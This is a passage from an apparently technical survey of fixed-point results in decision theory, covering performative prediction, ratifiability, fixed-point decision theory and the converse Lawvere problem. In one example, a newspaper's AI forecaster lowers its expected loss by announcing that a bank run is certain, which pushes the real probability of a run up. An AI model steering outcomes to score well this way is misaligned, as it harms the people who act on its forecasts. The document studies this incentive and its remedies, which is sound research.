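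*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is a contraction f whose only fixed point is that forecast, but for which another forecast scores better. Such cases are typical. If f is a smooth function drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability is optimal. Near a fixed point, a small change in the forecast reduces accuracy very little but usually has a larger effect on how predictable the event is. For example, if f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 0.3, but announcing about 0.23 gives the lowest expected squared error, and the true probability is then about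 0.29.

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for squared error and two outcomes, the best forecast differs from the true probability by at most half the maximum slope of f. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the best forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true distribution.

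With two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes then vary enormously between probabilities. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert is paid millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

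The incentive can also favour a bad outcome. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system announces the probability p of a bank run, and depositors respond so that the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09. But the system minimizes its expected loss by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability of a run 0.946 and the expected loss 0.054. The lowest expected loss for forecasts near 0 is about 0.078.

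The remedy is to stop the forecaster from taking its own influence into account. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider forecasters that optimise only the match between forecast and outcome. A stop gradient does this during training by treating the outcome's probability, q = f(p), as a constant when calculating how to change the forecast p. For squared error, the gradient is then 2(p − q), and a small step against it moves the forecast towards f(p). With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, training therefore ends at the fixed point, 0.5. Following the full gradient, 0.2 − 0.4p, downhill leads away from 0.5 to 0 or 1.

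Prediction markets give a similar result. If each trader has little weight, nobody gains much by moving the price to change the event, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point. These methods produce honest forecasts without optimising which fixed point they reach, so it may be a bad one. In the bank example, repeatedly correcting any forecast that starts above 0.6 leads to 0.9.

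Another approach is to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the forecast. If a forecast can affect a patient only through the doctor's treatment, the forecaster can state the chance of recovery under each treatment. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this conditioning makes the forecasting problem well defined, but that the usual proper scoring rules still fail to elicit correct forecasts.

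For example, suppose treatment A cures half of all patients and treatment B cures a tenth. After an honest forecast the doctor chooses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A never works, the doctor chooses B, the expected error falls to 0.09, and nobody tests the false claim about A. Chen and others proposed in 2014 that the decision maker could sometimes choose at random, so that every claim has some chance of being tested.

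### When retraining converges

Machine learning systems often influence the data later used to retrain them. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative.

Let θ be a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using the model. Retraining replaces θ with the parameters that have the lowest expected loss on D(θ). A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, so it is a fixed point of retraining. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that results from its own use. In the example with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1.

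Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data do not react too strongly. Their condition uses three numbers:

- **ε** limits how strongly the data react. If θ moves by a distance d, D(θ) moves by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which probability must move to turn one into the other.
- **β** limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data.
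- **γ** is a lower bound on how strongly the loss curves upwards as a function of the parameters.

When θ moves by d, the gradient of the expected loss changes by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies distances by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, retraining is a contraction, and by Banach's theorem repeated retraining converges to the only stable model. For a single forecast under squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of f is below 1 in absolute value.

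Convergence can fail if any of these assumptions fails. For example, suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which has no curvature in θ. If θ is positive, y is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. The next retraining moves it to 1, and θ keeps alternating between the two. This happens however small ε is, even though 0 is a stable point.

A stable model can exist even when retraining does not converge to it. If the parameters form a compact convex set and the loss is convex and continuous, the best parameters for any given data form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

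Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the linear example L is 1, so the bound is 0.6, and the actual gap is 0.5. Because stable models can be far from optimal, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic identify conditions under which the loss is convex even when it includes the model's influence on the data, and give algorithms for minimising that loss directly (*Outside the Echo Chamber*, 2021).

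The convergence theorem does not cover typical neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending only on the model's predictions, whichever parameters produced them. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from other models of people who adapt to an algorithm mainly in that it assumes a smooth reaction and does not specify what those people want.

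### Choices that undermine themselves

An agent's choice can also change which option is best. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called a choice ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent expects to make it. In a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, no definite choice passes this test. A traveller in Damascus can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the traveller will be in tomorrow and will go there. The traveller dies if the prediction is right.

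In the version used by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, survival is worth 10 and death 0. Death predicts the traveller's policy, and if the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability p, so does Death. Aleppo is then worth 10(1 − p) and Damascus 10p:

| Probability p of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
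| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

The traveller's best responses form the same set-valued map that illustrated Kakutani's theorem, and its only fixed point is 1/2.

Bell and colleagues also consider an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. Aleppo is then worth 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, while Damascus is still worth 10p. The two are equal when p = 2/3, so the traveller should go to Aleppo with probability 2/3.

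Brian Skyrms described deliberation as a process that can lead to such a fixed point. The agent starts with some probabilities for its own actions and calculates what each action is worth given those probabilities. It then shifts some probability towards the better actions and calculates again. The transformation from Nash's second proof gives one way to make this shift. If the traveller starts with a 0.6 probability of going to Aleppo and divides the gains by 10 to keep the steps small, the probability falls to 0.54, then to 0.52, and approaches 0.5.

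*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) uses this idea to repair causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. Arntzenius proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who settles on either city can see that the other would be better. Arntzenius considers this instability a problem and develops a deliberational decision theory to avoid it. Ordinary game theory follows from his theory under certain conditions.

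But equal probabilities don't determine where the traveller goes. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Skyrms sometimes treats indecision as only having certain degrees of belief about what one will do, with no chance mechanism to resolve it. The theory then specifies what the traveller should expect to do without specifying which option to choose.

*Dicing with death* discusses a variant in which the traveller can also toss a coin to choose the city. Suppose the toss costs 1 and Death cannot predict how it will land. Tossing is then worth 4, but at the point of indecision each city seems to be worth 5. Deliberation therefore ends with the traveller undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin. Something other than deliberation must break the tie, and if Death can predict how it will be broken, the traveller gets 0.

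Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, raises a different objection, about problems described by Andy Egan in which the agent's own inclinations are evidence about what each option is worth. Arntzenius and David Wallace had argued that deliberation in such cases ends in a mixed decision. Plommer argues that this often depends on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers a proposal by James Joyce that leads to a similar process of deliberation.

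The result can also depend on where deliberation starts. Bell and colleagues use a coordination game in which an agent and its opponent follow the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. If the agent chooses *a* with probability x, then *a* is worth 2x and *b* is worth 1 − x, so the ratifiable values of x are 0, 1/3 and 1. Gradual deliberation that starts below 1/3 ends with both players choosing *b*, although each would get more if both chose *a*.

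### What learners converge to

Bell and colleagues study agents that learn from rewards that depend on their policy as well as their actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car. On any single day, careful driving may be best because other drivers don't know how the car will behave. But once drivers learn that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of the cars.

The agents in the study estimate the value of each action from experience. Over time they explore less and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the limiting policy is ratifiable. If the agent kept taking an action that was worse than another, its estimates would eventually reflect this, and the agent would abandon that policy.

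The limit need not be the best policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. Taking only that box is worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. Since taking both is worth 5 more for any p, always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

If rewards vary continuously with the policy, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists, but the learner may not find it. An ε-greedy agent explores with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward, so it never mixes two actions evenly. In Death in Damascus, its average reward for ε = 0.01 is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2, compared with 5 for an even mixture.

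A softmax agent can do better. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is a temperature that falls towards zero. In the asymmetric problem, it goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3 when the estimate for Aleppo is higher by T ln 2, a difference that shrinks to zero as T falls. In simulations, the agent reliably reached this probability if T fell slowly enough.

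Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy gives each probability 1/3. When a softmax agent's policy is near this one, experience moves it away, and they prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges. They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a loss counted ten times as much as a win. Both kinds of agent appeared to cycle indefinitely, but Bell and colleagues could not prove this.

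These failures come from assigning values to single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites them as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent represents uncertainty by a set of possibilities and plans using a lower bound on the expected reward. It applies to small problems whose state doesn't change, including Newcomb-like ones.

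### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

In 2023 Abram Demski described fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, whose main ideas he credits to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others. The agent starts with a function b from probability distributions to probability distributions, where b(p) is what it thinks would actually be the case if it adopted the beliefs p. It must choose beliefs with b(p) = p, so that adopting them doesn't make them wrong, and among these it chooses the ones with the highest expected utility. If b is continuous and maps a compact convex set of distributions to itself, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one such p exists.

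In an example from Hilary Greaves, Bob's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is therefore accurate, so he can't use accuracy to choose among them. Under FixDT, he should be certain of success because he wants to get across.

The theory needs no separate list of actions, because an agent can act by choosing what to believe. For example, a designer can connect a robot's motor so that it turns on when the robot is confident that it will. Suppose that, in the problems above, the agent takes each action with the probability it believes it will, and the predictor also responds to those beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, every probability of taking one box is then self-consistent, and FixDT selects probability 1, which earns 10. Ratifiability rejects that choice because it compares actions while holding the prediction fixed. In Death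 in Damascus, the expected reward is 20p(1 − p), so FixDT selects p = 1/2, as ratifiability does.

Demski doubts that an agent could learn b from experience. Suppose the true reaction to its confidence p that a motor will turn on is 3p² − 2p³, and the agent wants the motor on. A false hypothesis holds that the reaction is p/2. If the agent gives the two equal weight, its overall belief is

b(p) = 0.25p + 1.5p² − p³,

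whose only fixed point between 0 and 1 is 0. The agent therefore expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the agent learns nothing that would favour the true one. In this example, the false hypothesis has this effect whenever its weight is above 0.2.

If the agent gives the false hypothesis a weight of only 0.1, it can choose a fixed point near 0.94. The motor then turns on about 99% of the time, which favours the true hypothesis and moves later fixed points closer to 1. The outcomes are closer to 1 than the agent's beliefs were because 1 is a stable fixed point of the true reaction. Near an unstable fixed point, the outcomes are further from it than the beliefs were, so they count against hypotheses that point to it. Demski therefore expects agents to learn stable fixed points at best, even when an unstable one would be better.

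One reader saw nothing wrong with considering only stable fixed points, and sketched how an agent could learn which of two systems it controls and which is a fair coin. This reader also noted that FixDT still lacks a precise version for repeated decisions, which any theorem about learning would need. Another reader compared the untested belief to the possibility that some bizarre ritual would create utopia, which no sensible agent would check either. The second reader also suggested finding unstable fixed points by looking for a region where beliefs push outwards on all sides, since such a region must contain a fixed point. Demski replied that in a market of hypotheses like the one in logical induction, a trader who held the price at an unstable point would make no profit on average and would eventually go broke.

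Designers could make good outcomes stable by having the motors favour them. But the motors would then need information about which outcomes are good, and would be making part of the decision. The agent could instead bias its beliefs towards success. Demski imagines a news network that lowers its forecasts of bank runs by 10% to prevent panics. Its forecasts would no longer be accurate, and viewers who noticed the bias could add the 10% back.

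## Whether a space of agents can contain every continuous policy

In Higuchi's example of Lawvere's theorem, the collection of all sets of natural numbers contains a description of every permitted map from the collection to itself. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, first posted in 2017, Garrabrant (2018) asked whether a space of agents could similarly contain every continuous policy.

Suppose each agent observes one other agent and then cooperates with some probability. Let X be the set of all agents, and let h(A, B) be the probability that A cooperates on observing B. Garrabrant wants X to be a topological space, which is a set with enough structure to say which functions on it are continuous. He asks for two properties:

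- The function h is continuous, so a small change in either agent changes the probability only slightly.
- For every continuous function g from X to [0, 1], there is an agent A with h(A, B) = g(B) for every agent B.

A continuous function from X to [0, 1] is a continuous policy, so the second property means that every continuous policy belongs to some agent. If the set of all these policies, written [0, 1]^X, has a suitable topology, the two properties together amount to a continuous surjection from X to [0, 1]^X.

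### What a solution would have to look like

Such a space would give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself. The policy that responds to each agent A with probability f(h(A, A)) is continuous, so some agent P follows it. As in Lawvere's proof, applying the policy to P itself gives h(P, P) = f(h(P, P)), so h(P, P) is a fixed point of f. The space would link the diagonal and topological families of fixed point theorems. Garrabrant calls the question the converse Lawvere problem. We already know that the fixed points exist, and we are looking for the surjection from which Lawvere's theorem would derive them.

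Cantor's diagonal argument does not rule out a space of agents that contains every continuous policy, because the argument would need a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point, and none exists. Counting does not rule it out either. A continuous function on [0, 1] is determined by its values at the rational numbers, so there are no more such functions than points in [0, 1].

If probabilities are replaced by points on a circle, a space of agents cannot contain every continuous policy, because a rotation of the circle is continuous and has no fixed point. Garrabrant uses this as a quick test of proposed constructions, since any construction that would work equally well for the circle must contain a mistake.

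The diagonal h(A, A) also excludes some candidates for X. If agent P follows the policy g, then g(P) = h(P, P), so if every continuous policy is followed by some agent, every continuous policy must agree with the diagonal somewhere. Suppose X consists of all infinite bit strings, and two strings are close if they agree on many initial bits. This space is compact, so for some n the first n bits of A determine h(A, A) to within 1/6. We can therefore use the first n bits to divide the strings into a group where h(A, A) is below 2/3 and a group where it is above 1/3. The policy that gives 1 on the first group and 0 on the second is continuous but never agrees with the diagonal, so no agent follows it.

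The interval [0, 1] fails as a choice of X for another reason. Because h is continuous on a compact square, there is a positive distance δ such that moving B by less than δ changes h(A, B) by less than 1/2, whichever agent A is. A policy that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of δ/2 is continuous, but no agent in the space has it, because it changes by more than 1/2 over a distance less than δ.

Garrabrant first asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0, 1]^X, meaning a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous. Sam Eisenstat showed that none exists. With a homeomorphism, the agent P in the proof above would vary continuously with f, and so would the fixed point h(P, P). But no continuous rule can choose a fixed point for every continuous function on [0, 1]. So in any solution, a small change in policy sometimes requires a jump to a quite different agent.

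### An exact FairBot

A stronger version of the problem would provide a FairBot, an agent that always cooperates with exactly the same probability as its opponent. Surjectivity alone does not guarantee one, because for any fixed agent A it gives an agent A′ that treats each B as B treats A, while FairBot has to treat each B as B treats FairBot.

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, calls a continuous function from X to Y ubiquitous if every continuous function from X to Y agrees with it at some point. He asks for a space X with a ubiquitous function from X to [0, 1]^X. Such a function is also surjective, because it must agree somewhere with each constant function.

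To obtain FairBot, assign to each agent B the policy "treat every A as A treats B". This assignment is continuous, so by ubiquity there is an agent F whose own policy is the one assigned to F. For every agent A,

h(F, A) = h(A, F).

We can construct an UnfairBot U in the same way, with h(U, A) = 1 − h(A, U). If every agent had to either cooperate or defect with certainty, FairBot F and U could not both exist, because F would have to do the same as U while U did the opposite of F. With probabilities, h(F, U) = h(U, F) = 1 − h(F, U), so both cooperate with probability 1/2.

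In the prisoner's dilemma, Garrabrant sets an agent's payoff to twice the opponent's probability of cooperating, minus its own. An agent that cooperates with FairBot with probability p gets 2p − p = p, so it does best by always cooperating. But the equation doesn't determine how two copies of FairBot play each other, because h(F, F) = h(F, F) holds for any probability. The FairBot that searches for proofs is less exact, but Löb's theorem guarantees that it cooperates with a copy of itself.

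### The search for a topological solution

One proposal in the comments on Garrabrant's post was to start with a reflexive domain, a space X with a continuous surjection φ from X onto the continuous functions from X to itself. Domain theory, which computer scientists use to give meanings to programs, supplies many examples. Suppose there are also continuous maps s from [0, 1] to X and r from X to [0, 1] such that r(s(t)) = t for every t. Any policy g then gives a continuous function from X to X that sends each B to s(g(B)). Some agent A has φ(A) equal to that function, and applying r to the function's outputs recovers g, so X would solve the problem.

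The usual domains have no such map r. They contain a least element ⊥, meaning "no information", and the only open set that contains ⊥ is the whole space. A continuous map to [0, 1] must therefore send every element arbitrarily close to its value at ⊥, so it is constant.

David Simmons proved that no metric space solves a version of the problem in which h and all policies must be uniformly continuous. Uniform continuity means that for any desired precision in the output, a single precision in the input is enough everywhere in the space. The requirement is natural if an agent must compute its response with a fixed amount of effort, whichever opponent it faces. Simmons chooses pairs of agents that are closer and closer together, and constructs a uniformly continuous policy that distinguishes the two agents in each pair more sharply than h can. If no such pairs exist, every policy is uniformly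 continuous, and there are more policies than agents by Cantor's theorem. A similar argument rules out locally compact Polish spaces, such as finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces, even if h and the policies only have to be continuous.

Stuart Armstrong had suggested the real line with the natural numbers removed. He later withdrew the idea, and in 2019 he proved that no manifold works, nor any union of countably many manifolds. (A manifold is a space that looks like Euclidean space near each point.) His proof uses the fact that these spaces are unions of countably many compact pieces:

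1. Choose a sequence of agents that converges to a further agent, and let Y consist of the sequence and its limit. Every continuous function on Y extends to a continuous policy on X, so a solution would have to produce all continuous functions on Y.
2. The agents in one compact piece of X produce a compact set of functions on Y. For any given margin, all the functions in this set come within that margin of their limits by the same point in the sequence.
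3. An arbitrarily small change to a function, made far enough along the sequence, breaks this shared limit. So the compact set contains no ball of functions, however small.
4. By Baire's theorem, countably many compact sets of this kind cannot fill the complete metric space of all continuous functions on Y.

### McCallum's preprint

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims that no topological space X solves the problem if [0, 1]^X has the suitable topology. The proof compares two theories that logicians use to measure how much a theorem assumes. Roughly, the weak theory RCA₀ proves that a set of numbers exists only if a program can compute it from sets already given. WKL₀ adds the principle that every infinite tree of finite bit strings has an infinite branch. McCallum cites a book by Stephen Simpson for the result that, over RCA₀, Brouwer's theorem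 is equivalent to this principle.

McCallum then takes a collection of sets that satisfies RCA₀ but not WKL₀ and contains the relevant information about a supposed solution. He says that the collection contains a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself but none of the function's fixed points. Lawvere's proof is constructive, so the supposed solution would yield a fixed point of that function within the collection, a contradiction.

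But no such function exists in one dimension. Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself in the collection, and let k(x) = f(x) − x, so that k(0) ≥ 0 and k(1) ≤ 0. There are two cases:

1. If k is 0 at some rational number, that number is a fixed point, and the collection contains every rational number.
2. Otherwise k is nonzero at every rational number. A program can find the sign of k at the midpoint of an interval by calculating k accurately enough. It then keeps the half on which k changes sign, and repeats. The intervals close in on a fixed point that the program has computed from f, so the collection contains this fixed point too.

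This argument proves the intermediate value theorem and can be formalized in RCA₀. The equivalence with WKL₀ holds only in higher dimensions. In 1963, V. P. Orevkov gave a computable map of the square to itself with no computable fixed point. A proof for the square would not settle Garrabrant's question, though, because a surjection onto the functions from X to [0, 1] does not automatically give one onto the functions from X to the square.

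No program can decide in general which of the two cases holds, so the argument does not give a single method for finding a fixed point of every f. This is related to the obstacle that rules out a homeomorphism. That obstacle does not rule out a surjection, because a surjection guarantees that an agent exists for each policy without providing a continuous way to find one.

The preprint also claims a positive result for a space with two topologies, in which each agent is a string with one bit for every countable ordinal. More functions are continuous under the topology used for the agent that acts than under the one used for the agent it observes. Higuchi points out that the diagonal argument then needs an extra condition so that the function h(A, A) is continuous in the second topology. McCallum says that his surjection meets this condition for [0, 1] and for balls of every dimension.

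This cannot be right for [0, 1], for the same reason that ordinary infinite bit strings fail. In the second topology, finitely many bits of A determine h(A, A) to within 1/6, so we can again divide the strings into two groups and define a continuous policy that never agrees with the diagonal. The proof also fails Garrabrant's circle test. McCallum remarks that his proof does not essentially use contractibility, the condition that a space can shrink continuously to a point within itself, and without that condition his theorem would cover the circle.

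The preprint therefore leaves Garrabrant's question where it was.

### A solution for programs with a reflective oracle

Eisenstat found a positive answer by replacing continuity with computability. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), the agents are programs that can toss coins and consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of such programs. If we number the programs, a policy is a function from the natural numbers to [0, 1]. The policy is computable with the oracle if some program, given n, always halts and outputs 1 with exactly the probability the policy assigns to n, and 0 otherwise.

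Eisenstat's theorem states that there is a function h(e, n), itself computable with the oracle, whose rows include every policy of this kind. Without an oracle, programs that never halt stand in the way of such a table. Eisenstat removes this difficulty by converting every program e into one that halts with probability 1. On input n, the converted program works as follows:

1. Start with the interval [0, 1].
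2. Ask the oracle whether e, on input n, outputs 1 with probability above the midpoint of the interval.
3. Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, output the oracle's answer. If it lands tails, keep the upper half of the interval after the answer 1 or the lower half after the answer 0, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose e always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle's answers are then 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.3. The converted program outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. It therefore outputs 1 with probability

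1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 0.3.

Let h(e, n) be the probability that the converted program outputs 1. If e always halts, the conversion leaves its probabilities unchanged, so row e of the table is the policy that e computes. If e sometimes runs forever, the conversion divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. A program with the oracle can carry out the conversion for any e and n, so h is computable with the oracle too.

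The diagonal argument no longer produces a policy outside the table. The policy 1 − h(n, n) is computable with the oracle, so it is some row p. Then h(p, p) = 1 − h(p, p), which gives h(p, p) = 1/2.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own source code, which extends the result to the ubiquitous version. This makes FairBot easy to write. It reads the opponent's program, obtains its own code, and follows the three steps above, querying the oracle about how likely the opponent is to cooperate with FairBot. It halts with probability 1, even against its own copy, because it queries the oracle instead of running the opponent.

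Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem in every finite dimension. He gives the oracle enough information to calculate a continuous function f, then applies Lawvere's diagonal argument to a list of programs, one for each coordinate. As Eisenstat acknowledges, the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist relies on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

The original topological question remained open, but Eisenstat finds the computable version equally satisfying for the study of reflective agents. The computable theorem does not show that similar agents have similar policies, which Garrabrant wanted, because the numbering of programs has no useful notion of closeness. But its agents could be written as code, if an oracle were available to run them.

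### A universe in which the natural numbers cover the reals

The second positive answer uses a topos, a mathematical universe with its own versions of sets and functions. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2026) constructs a topos in which there is a surjection from the natural numbers onto the real numbers. The axiom of choice need not hold in a topos, and neither must the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is true or false. A topos is also a cartesian closed category, so Lawvere's theorem applies.

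One of Cantor's proofs that the real numbers are uncountable shows why this might be possible. Given a list of numbers a₀, a₁, a₂, …, we build a shrinking sequence of intervals, each avoiding the next number on the list. Starting with [0, 1], we can move to [0, 0.2] if a₀ is above 0.4, or to [0.8, 1] if a₀ is below 0.6. If a₀ is between 0.4 and 0.6, both moves are allowed and we have to pick one.

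A program that receives approximations to a₀ can always find an allowed move. But if it receives different approximations to the same number, it may make the other move and end up with a different real number. Joseph Miller saw that this dependence offers a way around Cantor's proof. He counted a program as computing a number from a list only if it gives the same number for every way of representing the list. He then proved that there is a list μ(0), μ(1), μ(2), … of numbers in [0, 1] such that whenever program n computes a number in [0, 1] from the list in this sense, that number is μ(n).

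So a program designed to compute a number missing from the list instead computes the list's entry at the program's own index. For instance, let program n compute 1 − μ(n). The result does not depend on how the list is represented, so μ(n) = 1 − μ(n), and μ(n) = 1/2.

Miller's proof uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. For any list a and program n, let Jₙ(a) be the smallest interval containing every result program n might give for a representation of a. If the program never finishes narrowing down its result, every number it never excludes counts as a possible result. Let F(a) be the set of all lists b with b(n) in Jₙ(a) for every n. Each F(a) is nonempty and convex, and F has a closed graph, so some list μ belongs to F(μ). If program n computes the same number x from every representation of μ, then Jₙ(μ) contains only x, so μ(n) = x.

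In the topos of Bauer and Hanson, a number in [0, 1] exists only if some program computes it from every representation of μ. The number of that program gives its place on the list, so μ is a surjection from the natural numbers onto [0, 1]. The same is true of the Hilbert cube, whose points are infinite lists of numbers in [0, 1]. If program m computes such a list, there is a simple way to obtain from m and n the number ℓ(m, n) of a program that computes only the nth entry. The function

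h(m, n) = μ(ℓ(m, n))

is then a table whose rows include every infinite list of numbers in [0, 1].

If we read the natural numbers as agents, this table has an agent for every policy in the topos. Lawvere's theorem then gives a fixed point for every function from [0, 1] to itself. Since one natural number can encode a pair of natural numbers, similar tables exist for lists of points in the n-dimensional cube and in the Hilbert cube. Brouwer's theorem therefore holds in every finite dimension and for the Hilbert cube, without any assumption of continuity.

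In classical mathematics, a function can avoid having a fixed point by jumping over the line y = x. Bauer and Hanson show that no function from the reals to the reals in their topos has a jump, though they could not determine whether all such functions are continuous. A program that reads a probability exactly and outputs 1 only if it is below 1/2 therefore has no counterpart there. The construction is also consistent with the circle having a rotation with no fixed point. The points of the circle are countable in the topos, but the infinite lists of those points are not, because such a rotation exists.

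Miller's list resembles a reflective oracle in several ways:

| | Reflective oracle | Miller's list |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | the answer to a question about program M and threshold p | the result of program n |
| When its value is forced | M outputs 1 with probability above p, or 0 with probability above 1 − p | program n computes the same number from every representation of the list |
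| What is allowed otherwise | any probability of answering 1 | any number in Jₙ(μ) |
| Entry for a program that does the opposite of its own entry | 1/2, if the threshold is 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Theorem behind the existence proof | Kakutani's, in infinitely many dimensions | Kakutani's, in infinitely many dimensions |

The resemblance is only an observation, as neither Eisenstat nor Bauer and Hanson show how to obtain one object from the other. The programs also differ. Those that consult a reflective oracle receive random answers about one another's probabilities, while those in Miller's construction use no randomness and can read every number on the list to any accuracy they need.
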